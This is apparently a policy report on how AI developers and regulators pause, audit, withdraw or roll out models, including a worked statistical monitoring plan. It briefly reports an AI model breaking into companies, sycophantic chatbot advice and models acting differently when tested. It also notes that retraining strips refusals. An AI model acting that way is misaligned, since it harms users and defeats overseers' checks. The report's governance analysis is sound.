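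Investors can discourage a pause too. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's prospectus warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. That warning gives the company some protection when it does slow down, since shareholders can't easily claim they weren't told. Some critics suspect that talk of a pause is advertising. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company called for an industry-wide slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to go public. The timing is consistent with either advertising or a sincere warning.

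Finally, a developer controls most of the evidence about its own products, and officials can't act on evidence they haven't seen, as with Cruise's incomplete account of its accident. Amodei conceded in September that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Google did not disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies until the Wall Street Journal asked about it, some four months later. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident from May 2026 under the EU's rules, and suggests that the unclear scope of the reporting duty may be partly to blame.

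### Whether companies can restrain themselves

At least one developer seems to have voluntarily delayed a release despite commercial pressure. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic made that decision before the July incidents made caution popular. However, this is Amodei's own account, and selected organisations had access to Mythos for part of that time.

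OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was probably costly as well, because it had already paid to develop the model and had planned to release it in October. Anthropic's six-week delay may set it back further than it would have a year earlier. In November, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests advanced AI, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, six weeks of development produces about as much improvement as twelve weeks did a year earlier.

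There is also evidence that companies show less restraint under pressure. The exception in Anthropic's February policy explicitly concerns competitors. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace. Google did not slow down either, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

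These examples can't show how often companies choose restraint, because companies announce their pauses but seldom disclose when they overruled worried staff. The public knows about the testers' unease in April 2025 mainly because the launch went wrong and OpenAI explained why.

A short pause might also protect the revenue of a company under political and public pressure. By autumn 2026 both companies faced angry politicians and the prospect of regulation, and more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A pause made for commercial reasons is no less useful, but it gives little reason to expect another without public scrutiny.

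Commercial pressure therefore does not always prevent self-restraint, but it seems to affect what companies are willing to stop and for how long. The pauses described here lasted weeks or a few months, or have no fixed end, and all concerned training or new releases. None removed a model that customers were already using, which would have cost more and been harder to reverse quietly. OpenAI did withdraw the sycophantic ChatGPT update, but it had an earlier version ready to replace it.

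### Outside checks on the developer

Three remedies were under discussion or in use by December 2026:

| | What outsiders can see | Who pays | Power to stop a release | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Internal tools, training processes and safety practices | Terms not public, but evaluators must not depend on the company financially | None, though they can publish | METR has worked inside Anthropic since October, and OpenAI has promised something similar |
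| Auditors under the White House accord | Whether the company's own controls work | Not specified, presumably the company | None | Six companies have signed, with no common auditor or method |
| Coordinated pause | Nothing without separate inspection | Each company bears its own losses | Yes, if everyone keeps to it | No known agreement |

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun this work.

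Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without prior approval, but Anthropic can require them to remove certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that if METR thinks the cuts are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut.

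UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish them. Readers told that "independent evaluators" approved a model would need to know which tier those evaluators were in.

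Testing only the finished model misses a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and that the risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the 2026 incidents support its case. Several happened during testing, so an evaluator who arrived just before release would have been too late.

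Anthropic requires evaluators to own no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally, though this may still allow some payment. Evaluators also depend on Anthropic for access, which it provides voluntarily and could presumably withdraw. An evaluator that wanted to keep its access might soften its criticism, even if its contract let it publish freely.

The group of researchers is also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. He predicted that six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Mowshowitz adds that developers have not delivered the full access they promised,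 because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

METR can't order Anthropic to stop anything. It could still affect a release by publishing a warning, which would alert officials and make it harder for the company to claim later that it hadn't known of a danger. But publication takes time, and the company could release the model first. Anthropic could fix this without a new law by agreeing to delay a release for, say, 14 days if METR objected in writing. That would give METR a limited pause authority, and Anthropic would still make the final decision.

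Checking Anthropic's own pause would be an easier first use of the arrangement. METR's team could report whether pretraining started in January, what had improved by then and whether the company had kept to its 14-day wait.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

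Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already seems to be such a committee.

The auditor's task is narrower than that of a monitoring board, which would start from harms to users and ask how often they happened. The auditor assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If a developer scanned conversations for signs of cyberattacks but not for signs of psychosis, an auditor could truthfully report that the scanning worked as intended even if the chatbot was harming vulnerable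 users.

The accord also lets the signatories choose their own auditors and methods. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. If one company's auditor reads internal logs for six months and another's interviews managers for a week, both companies could claim to have kept the promise. The four commitments require companies to fix problems but do not mention halting a release while a problem remains.

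The accord may matter more as a draft of future rules, since it acknowledges that lawmakers might eventually enact its measures. By December, the clearest sign of the accord in practice was the METR arrangement. Anthropic linked that arrangement to the accord but had promised it before signing.

### Pausing together

A coordinated pause would most directly address the fear of falling behind. If every leading developer stopped for six weeks, none would fall behind the others, although all would lose some revenue and developers outside the agreement could catch up.

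In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, probably largely because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. A third step would be to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, whose compliance would be even harder to check.

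Even Amodei, in November, called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz objects that this mixes the question of whether a halt is feasible with whether it is desirable, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that everyone joined. If he would, the obstacle is coordination, but if he opposes even that pause, better verification methods would not change his mind.

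Verification would matter for a shorter pause too. In the example of the two developers, each would pause only if it expected the other to do so, and neither can see into the other's data centres. Evaluators inside both companies could confirm that training had stopped. METR's position at Anthropic is a start, but Google and the other leading developers would need similar evaluators before any of them could rely on such checks. The pauses of 2026 involved no such arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic paused different work at different times, each on its own terms, while Google kept releasing models.

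## What halting a released model can undo

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 mostly affected training and new releases, so few customers lost anything they were already using. In March 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, led OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT there for four weeks. Two years later, the Garante acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose underlying model anyone could already download.

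### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

The Garante's president issued the ChatGPT order alone as an emergency measure on 30 March 2023, and the authority ratified it on 8 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Garante was investigating a possible data breach. It also said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models.

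According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order restricted OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data as soon as the company received it, and OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy. The order itself did not ban ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reports that Altman said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government.

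The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, set out the conditions for lifting its order. By the end of April, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, let them correct or erase false statements about themselves, and ask users their age. It had until 30 September to introduce a proper age verification system. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, according to Chan's *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (2023).

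Most of the halts described so far had no such restart criteria. The Garante wrote its criteria after the halt, but it published them within two weeks and let OpenAI resume before finishing the slower work. None of the criteria required OpenAI to retrain its model without the data that, in the Garante's view, it had collected unlawfully.

The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken data protection law, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that the block still achieved something, because OpenAI changed its product within weeks.

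### What happened to programmers' work

The block also served as a natural experiment for economists. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, from Monday to Thursday in the weeks before and after the block began.

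On a typical day, about 23 percent of these users did some productive work on public projects, and the block had no significant effect on that share. But it reduced the share who closed an issue (marked a reported bug or task as finished) on a given day by 0.45 percentage points, about a third of the average.

Less experienced users, those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT may have been giving them faulty code whose errors they couldn't spot, or it may have distracted them. The effect on output shrank within days.

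The 2024 paper replaces an earlier version that had a more dramatic result. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 percent for two days. That figure came from a smaller sample of about 8,000 users and covered only new software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation.

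*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and found clearer harm. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it, and estimates that losing ChatGPT reduced Italians' productivity by 6.4 percent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. It also found that ChatGPT improved beginners' productivity most, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners did better without it. Both results could be right if beginners made fewer mistakes in the first few days without ChatGPT but missed its help over a month. The studies also used different comparison countries and measures, so the disagreement is unresolved.

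Some Italians looked for a way around the block. On the first working day, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index of relative interest. The number of people using Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals where a connection comes from, was nearly 10 percent higher that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for actual VPN use, so they don't know how many people got back to ChatGPT.

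Evasion also makes monitoring less accurate. Someone in Italy who used a VPN would appear to be connecting from another country, so a board that counted users by location would wrongly conclude that this person was no longer exposed.

### DeepSeek and the limits of an order

The Garante asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January 2025. The next day DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, though it still worked for people who had already installed it, Reuters reported. The two companies behind DeepSeek then replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data, according to its *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

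Compliance was only partial. Longo reports in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the website and the installed apps continued to work. In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force and DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. But the following month the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced that DeepSeek had agreed to display permanent warnings, in Italian, that its answers might be wrong, which suggests that people in Italy could still reach the service.

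Even full compliance would have left the model available. DeepSeek had published the weights (parameters) of its R1 model ten days before the order, and anyone could use and modify them, as datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* notes. This hardly mattered for the Garante's purposes, because a person in Milan who runs the model on a private computer sends no data to China. But if the concern had been a dangerous ability in the model itself, such as helping with cyberattacks, the order would not have stopped people from using their own copies.

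### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

1. The developer uploads the weights, a set of files containing billions of numbers, to a public website.
2. People download the files and run the model on their own or rented computers. The developer can't see what they do with it or switch it off.
3. Some of them alter the model. They may compress it to fit a smaller machine or train it further, which can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. They can also leave out separate safeguards, such as the classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside Fable 5.
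4. People share the original and altered versions on other websites or directly with one another. An altered file no longer matches the original, so an automatic search for exact copies will miss it.
5. If the developer deletes the original files, it stops downloads only from that page. A court can order known websites to remove their copies, but it can't find the ones on private computers.

Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week, in March 2023, somebody posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies continued to circulate.

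Suppose a million people download a model and 99 percent of them obey a request to delete it. That leaves 10,000 copies, and anyone who has one can make a million more. Recalling 99 percent of cars with faulty brakes would remove almost all the danger, because owners can't copy the cars that remain.

A developer can still stop hosting the files and ask other websites to do the same, which makes the model harder to find. It can withhold updates, so that the model gradually becomes less attractive than newer ones. It can warn users, and businesses that have built the model into a product have good reason to listen. Cloud companies can refuse to run the model, which is an obstacle when the model is very large. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so the full version needs expensive hardware that few individuals own. These measures mostly affect law-abiding users, because a determined criminal can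 keep using an old copy.

### Damage that remains after a halt

A halt also can't reverse harm that has already happened. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors 21 months after Sewell Setzer's death. OpenAI's April 2025 rollback spared users further flattery, but it could not repair a relationship that someone had ended on the chatbot's advice.

A model's outputs can also outlast it. In January 2026 xAI restricted its chatbot Grok after people had used it to make sexualised images of real women. The restriction made new images harder to produce, but it could not delete those that people had saved or reposted. The Garante (2026) formally warned people who use Grok, ChatGPT and similar services to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. The warning may deter some of them, but it doesn't remove existing deepfakes either.

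Skills may not return immediately either. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 percent of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It also did not test whether the doctors would have recovered their skill if the AI had been withdrawn for good.

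No halt has lasted long enough to show whether lost jobs would come back. Employers could start hiring junior staff again, but someone who couldn't get a first job in 2024 would now compete with newer graduates. In Canada, people who graduated during a recession earned less for up to ten years, according to 2012 research by Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues. If AI has reduced junior hiring, a halt might help the next graduates much more than those already affected.

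### Removing GPT-4o

A halt can also cause harm, as OpenAI found when it replaced GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025 it introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. Some users missed the older model as a friend, and others protested because they had built their work around it. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake and promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

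On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, but at ChatGPT's scale that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them protested again, and this time the company did not reverse its decision.

OpenAI did not present either removal as a safety measure, but a monitoring board that halted a chatbot would face the same problem. OpenAI's October 2025 estimate implied that about 1.2 million users a week were emotionally attached to ChatGPT. These users may suffer most from a flattering model and also from its removal.

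There is fairly good evidence that changing or withdrawing a model can distress users, but little evidence that it causes lasting harm. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied users of Replika, a companion app that removed erotic role play in 2023. Some users felt that their companion had become someone else and mourned the loss. The researchers did not show that the change caused long-term illness. Nobody seems to have measured whether crises among GPT-4o's users rose after either removal. OpenAI could have found out by withdrawing the model from randomly chosen groups of users on different dates.

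Doctors often reduce the dose of a drug gradually if stopping it causes withdrawal symptoms. Similarly, a board could close a chatbot to new users immediately but give existing users a few weeks' notice, with help for those in distress. Character.AI did something like this when it limited teenagers to two hours a day before ending their chats. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 had no transition, though few people could have become attached to it in three days. But a gradual exit prolongs exposure, so it would be a poor choice if the model were helping people plan suicides or cyberattacks.

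Attachment takes time to develop, which is a reason to look for harm early in a rollout, when few people depend on the product and halting it would cause little disruption.

### More evidence before less reversible steps

| Step in a release | Way back | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Preview for selected customers | Withdraw their access | What they have made or learned |
| General access on the developer's servers | Restore an earlier version | Harm to users, outputs in circulation, dependence |
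| Weights sent to approved researchers | Ask them to delete the files | Any leaked copy |
| Weights published for everyone | None | The model itself |

The harder a step is to reverse, the more evidence of safety a developer should have before taking it. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being harmful. If it is harmless, its release brings a total benefit *B*. If it is harmful, its release causes a net loss *L*. Release is worthwhile on average only if:

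$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

Suppose a harmless model is worth $10 million a month for two years, so *B* is $240 million, and a harmful one costs $100 million a month. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and a board halts it after two months, *L* is $200 million, and release makes sense as long as the chance of harm is below 55 percent. If the developer publishes the weights and the harm continues for the full two years, *L* is $2.4 billion and the limit falls to 9 percent. A developer who put the chance of harm at 20 percent could therefore justify hosting the model but not publishing its weights.

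The advantage of hosting depends on how quickly the harm is detected. If detection took 18 months, the limit for the hosted release would be only 12 percent. A harm that emerges slowly can therefore make a release nearly irreversible, even when the developer can switch the model off at any time.

Developers have sometimes treated open release as a separate decision. OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four sizes between February and November 2019 and looked for misuse before releasing the largest. In July 2025 it delayed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, for more safety tests, and Sam Altman noted that weights "can't be pulled back." OpenAI also trained a version of gpt-oss to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. That version did not reach the company's "High" risk level, and OpenAI released the model in August. This was the right kind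 of test because people who download a model can retrain it in the same way. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and a later training method might produce a more dangerous version.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that publishing the weights makes a model easier to check. Outside researchers can examine how it works, repeat one another's experiments and test it without the developer's permission. They can also keep studying the same version for years, whereas a closed model may become unavailable when its developer retires it.

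Open release also widens access. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to another company, and a small business can adapt one without paying for every answer. Users who become attached to an open-weight model can keep it, so they avoid the kind of loss that GPT-4o's users complained of. No government can suddenly cut off their access, as the American government did to allied agencies that relied on Mythos.

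Delay has drawbacks too. If Bonabi and colleagues are right, programmers without ChatGPT produced less and learned fewer new languages. In the example above, every month of waiting would cost $10 million if the model turned out to be harmless. Withholding a model also achieves little if equally capable ones can already be downloaded, because criminals can use those instead. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues therefore argued in 2024 that researchers should assess an open model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing technology.

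These are good reasons to publish many models, but they are weaker for a model with dangerous abilities that no downloadable model yet has. A developer can first offer such a model on its own servers, which gives the public much of the benefit while a board gathers evidence. It can also let selected researchers study the weights on secure computers, which allows much of the scrutiny with less risk of a leak. The hosted stage won't reveal everything people could do with altered copies, so the developer would still need tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Waiting delays open access by some months if the model proves safe enough to publish, but a developer that publishes a dangerous model can't correct the mistake.

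## A monitoring plan for a staged release, worked through with numbers

The plan below shows how a board could gather evidence while the developer can still restore the old version. It uses an invented update to a chatbot with 100 million weekly users, and a real board might reasonably choose other thresholds.

The developer gives the update to 1 percent of users, chosen at random, for two weeks, then to 10 percent for four weeks and 50 percent for eight. In the last stage, everyone gets it except a random holdout group of 1 percent, which stays on the old version until six months after the start.

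### How software companies release updates

Many software companies already release updates in stages, a practice inspired by clinical trials, according to *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023). In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) describe Uber's method, with an example in which an update reaches 1, 5, 20, 50 and then 100 percent of users over five days. The system tracks guardrail measures, such as how often the app crashes, which an update must not make worse. If one gets significantly worse than in a random control group, the developer or the system switches the update off. Zhao and colleagues tested the method by artificially changing a measure by about 5 percent in data from a real rollout. The method detected the change in at least 97 percent of runs, after about two days on average.

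Uber also releases machine-learning models to a small share of traffic first. If error rates or response times exceed set limits, the system automatically restores the last good version.

Microsoft uses a system called Gandalf to monitor updates to its cloud-computing service, Azure (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). Gandalf looks for unusual failures, works out which of the hundreds of updates under way that day probably caused them, and stops that update. It makes a first decision within about five minutes. A slower analysis takes about three hours and uses 30 days of data to find faults that emerge gradually. In one case, computers crashed one to three days after an update.

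Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in one major class of updates. About 92 percent of its alarms were correct, and no bad update in that class caused a major outage. These are Microsoft's own figures. Gandalf has no randomised control group, so it infers the cause of failures from when and where they occur.

The chatbot plan uses the same stages and automatic rollback as Uber's example, but a chatbot's harms are harder to observe. A crash is recorded within seconds, while a user's growing dependence on a chatbot may leave no record for months. Uber's control group also disappears once everyone has the update, so this plan keeps a holdout group.

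### Testing that allows constant checking

Software developers have the same problem with repeated checks as trial boards do. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) saw colleagues at Netflix repeatedly run ordinary tests during a release, and introduced tests designed for continuous use in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*. One test detected slower video starts after about 65 seconds, and another detected playback failures after 11 seconds. The old method would have taken at least 30 minutes.

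Such a test is called anytime-valid. If the update has no effect, the chance that it will ever raise an alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often analysts check the data and whenever they stop. The vaccine test described earlier also allows repeated checks, but analysts have to plan them in advance.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain the method as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the update is harmful. If it is harmless, the bets are fair, and a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If *E*ₙ is the gambler's money after *n* cases, and α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm, then for a harmless update:

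$$P\left(E_n \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha$$

For harms that can be counted, each bet is on which group the next case will come from. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) shows that this works even if the overall rate of cases changes over time. If an alarming news story leads more people in both groups to talk about a crisis, each group's share of the cases stays the same.

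Suppose the two groups are the same size and the board wants to detect a doubling of the harm. If the update is harmless, each case has a probability of 1/2 of coming from the new version. If it doubles the harm, the probability is 2/3. A case on the new version therefore multiplies *E* by (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3, and a case on the old version multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3. After 16 cases on the new version and 4 on the old:

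$$E_{20} = \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{16} \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{4} \approx 19.7$$

That is just short of 20. If the next case is on the new version, *E* rises to 26.3 and the board can stop, with a false-alarm risk of at most 5 percent.

However, the anytime-valid test requires the board to plan for more data. If the harm had doubled, a single test for an increase would need about 54 cases for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The anytime-valid test would stop after about 55 cases on average, but the board would need to allow for about 80 to have the same chance. *The Safe Logrank Test* (ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) describes the same trade-off for clinical trials. A board willing to fix an end date can recover some of the lost speed by using a threshold below 20, according to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026).

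### What each stage can detect

Suppose 0.07 percent of users on the old version show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. The table shows the smallest rise that a single test on one week's data would have an 80 percent chance of detecting, if the software identifies every case correctly. It uses the earlier sample-size formula, adjusted for groups of different sizes.

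| Users with the update | Detectable rise, compared with the 1% holdout | Extra cases a week from that rise | Detectable rise, compared with everyone on the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15.5% | 110 | 11.2% |
| 10 million | 11.2% | 780 | 3.6% |
| 50 million | 10.7% | 3,700 | 2.1% |
| 99 million | 10.6% | 7,400 | 10.6% |

In the second column, increasing the number of updated users from 10 million to 99 million barely helps detect a rise, because the holdout group is now too small. Its million members should produce about 700 cases a week, and chance alone typically changes that number by about 26, or 3.8 percent. More data from the new version can't remove that uncertainty, and an undetected rise could harm more people as the release expands.

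Until the last stage, the board can also use the people still waiting for the update as a control group, because the developer chose the order at random. This comparison is most sensitive when 50 percent of users have the update, and its sensitivity drops sharply when the rest get it, which is a good reason to make the 50 percent stage the longest. A 5 percent holdout group would reduce the smallest rise the board could detect after full release from 10.6 to 4.9 percent, but four million people would have to wait longer for any improvements.

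### Three kinds of trigger

The board writes a different kind of rule for each kind of evidence. The table gives one example of each.

| Trigger | Sample rule | Response | Restart criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single event | The update, acting as an agent, enters another organisation's computers without instructions | Everyone returns to the old version within an hour of confirmation | The developer finds the cause, and outside testers see no repeat in 3,000 attempts to provoke it |
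| Rate with a statistical limit | *E* reaches 20 in an anytime-valid test for a 15 percent rise in possible psychosis or mania | Everyone returns to the old version within 24 hours | A revised version repeats the first stage, and the data rule out a rise of more than 20 percent |
| Slow outcome | After 12 weeks, first-stage users score at least 0.05 standard deviations worse than the holdout group on emotional dependence | The last stage waits | The gap falls below 0.05 in a new survey, or a revised version closes it |

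One case is enough for the first rule because the rule is meant for events that almost never happen without the product. Meeting the restart criterion doesn't prove that the fault is gone. If 3,000 independent attempts produce no failure, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate in such tests is below 0.1 percent.

For the second rule, the board counts each user only once, when the software first flags them. Zhao and colleagues found that treating repeated observations of the same user as independent increases false alarms. Choosing 15 percent also keeps the board from halting over trivial differences, because *E* tends to shrink as cases accumulate if the true rise is less than about 7 percent.

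An update may raise no alarm only because too few people have used it. So before each expansion, the developer must also show that the data rule out a rise of more than 20 percent. The developer would use an anytime-valid confidence interval, which is wider than an ordinary one but stays reliable however often the board checks it. A limit of 15 percent would be better, but the first stage is so small that a harmless update could easily fail to meet it.

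The third rule uses a survey of 5,000 people from each group. If the update had no effect, the survey would show a gap of 0.05 or more less than 1 percent of the time. If the true effect were 0.085, the estimate for Facebook's effect on students' mental health, it would show such a gap about 96 percent of the time. But badly affected users may be less likely to answer. This rule only delays the last stage, because half of all users have the update by week 12 and suddenly removing it could upset people who have grown attached to it.

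If the board monitored several rates, it would need a stricter limit for each. To track five and keep the total false-alarm risk at 5 percent, it would stop only when *E* reached 100 for one of them. The smallest rise over the holdout group that it could detect in the first stage would then grow from about 16 to about 20 percent.

### Who decides, and how quickly

The developer's engineers monitor crashes and response times. An independent statistician calculates *E* every day from a list showing when the software flagged each user and which version that user had. The statistician doesn't need to read any conversations, although the developer's software still has to scan them. The board sees the results for both groups. The developer can see them too, which is one more reason to set the rules before the first stage.

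The first two rules take effect automatically. For a single event, the developer's safety officer or any board member can confirm the facts and trigger the rollback. The board then meets within three days. Only the board can cancel a rollback or approve a restart, and it must publish its reasons. The board decides on the slow outcome at a meeting in week 13.

An episode at Microsoft shows why the product team shouldn't have the power to override a halt. When Gandalf stopped an update during early testing, the team responsible insisted that the update hadn't caused the failures, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage. The team then investigated more closely and found that the update had caused the failures.

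The statistician also checks that each group contains the expected share of users. Lindon and Malek describe an anytime-valid test for this. If the groups should be equal but one is clearly smaller, there may be a fault in the assignment or the records, and the comparison can't be trusted until someone has found the cause.

If the developer changes the model during the rollout, the board decides whether the change is major. After a major change, the rollout returns to the 1 percent stage with *E* reset to 1, and any unresolved harm signal carries over. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* would treat any change to a model, its prompt or its rules as a new version, which is sensible for record-keeping but would be too strict as a reason to restart a 14-week rollout. The developer can make urgent security fixes to both versions at once, which preserves the comparison.

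Each restart brings a new risk of a false alarm. If the developer released ten harmless updates a year, each with a 5 percent risk, the chance of at least one mistaken rollback could be as high as 40 percent. The developer might accept that if rollbacks are brief. Otherwise, the board could set a higher limit for *E*, but real harm would then take longer to detect.

### Harm to people who don't use the chatbot

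Like any plan that relies on a holdout group, this one misses spillovers. If the update helps criminals write more convincing scam messages, victims will be equally common in both groups, so *E* will tend to stay near or below 1 however many people lose money.

The board could instead compare how often criminals use each version of the chatbot to write scams, but that would require the developer to recognise the scams. Reports from banks and police could prompt a review, though they would rarely show which model the criminals had used.

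### Users who leave during a pause

A rollback is less disruptive than a shutdown because users still have a working chatbot. Even so, some may leave for a competitor. Suppose a user's weekly risk of a crisis is 0.08 percent with the update, 0.07 percent with the old version and 0.12 percent with a competitor's chatbot. If a share *x* of users leave, the rollback reduces the average risk only if:

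$$0.07(1 - x) + 0.12x < 0.08$$

The rollback helps only if fewer than 20 percent of users leave for the competitor's chatbot. If that chatbot were as safe as the old version, the rollback would help however many people left. The board has no data on the competitor, so it can't tell which case applies. Developers could share comparable crisis rates, but those with bad results would have reason to refuse.

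### Catastrophes too rare to count

The plan's most serious weakness is that its statistical stopping rule can trigger only after cases of harm have occurred, about 55 on average in the example of a doubled harm. For an engineered epidemic, no number of cases is acceptable. An agent that breaks into one company's computers can serve as a warning, but a successful biological attack would be the disaster the plan is meant to prevent.

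A rollout without incidents is also weak evidence that no catastrophe will follow. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one of the 100 million users would promptly use the update to carry out a mass-casualty attack. The first stage has a 1 in 100 chance of including that person. If nothing happens during that stage, the probability that such a user exists falls from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. If nothing has happened by the end of the 50 percent stage, the probability is still about 5 percent when the developer is about to give the update to almost everyone else.

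This calculation assumes that the attacker waits to be selected at random. An attacker who opened 200 accounts would have an 87 percent chance of getting the update on at least one of them in the first stage. Random selection makes the comparison fair, but it does little to keep a dangerous ability away from a determined person.

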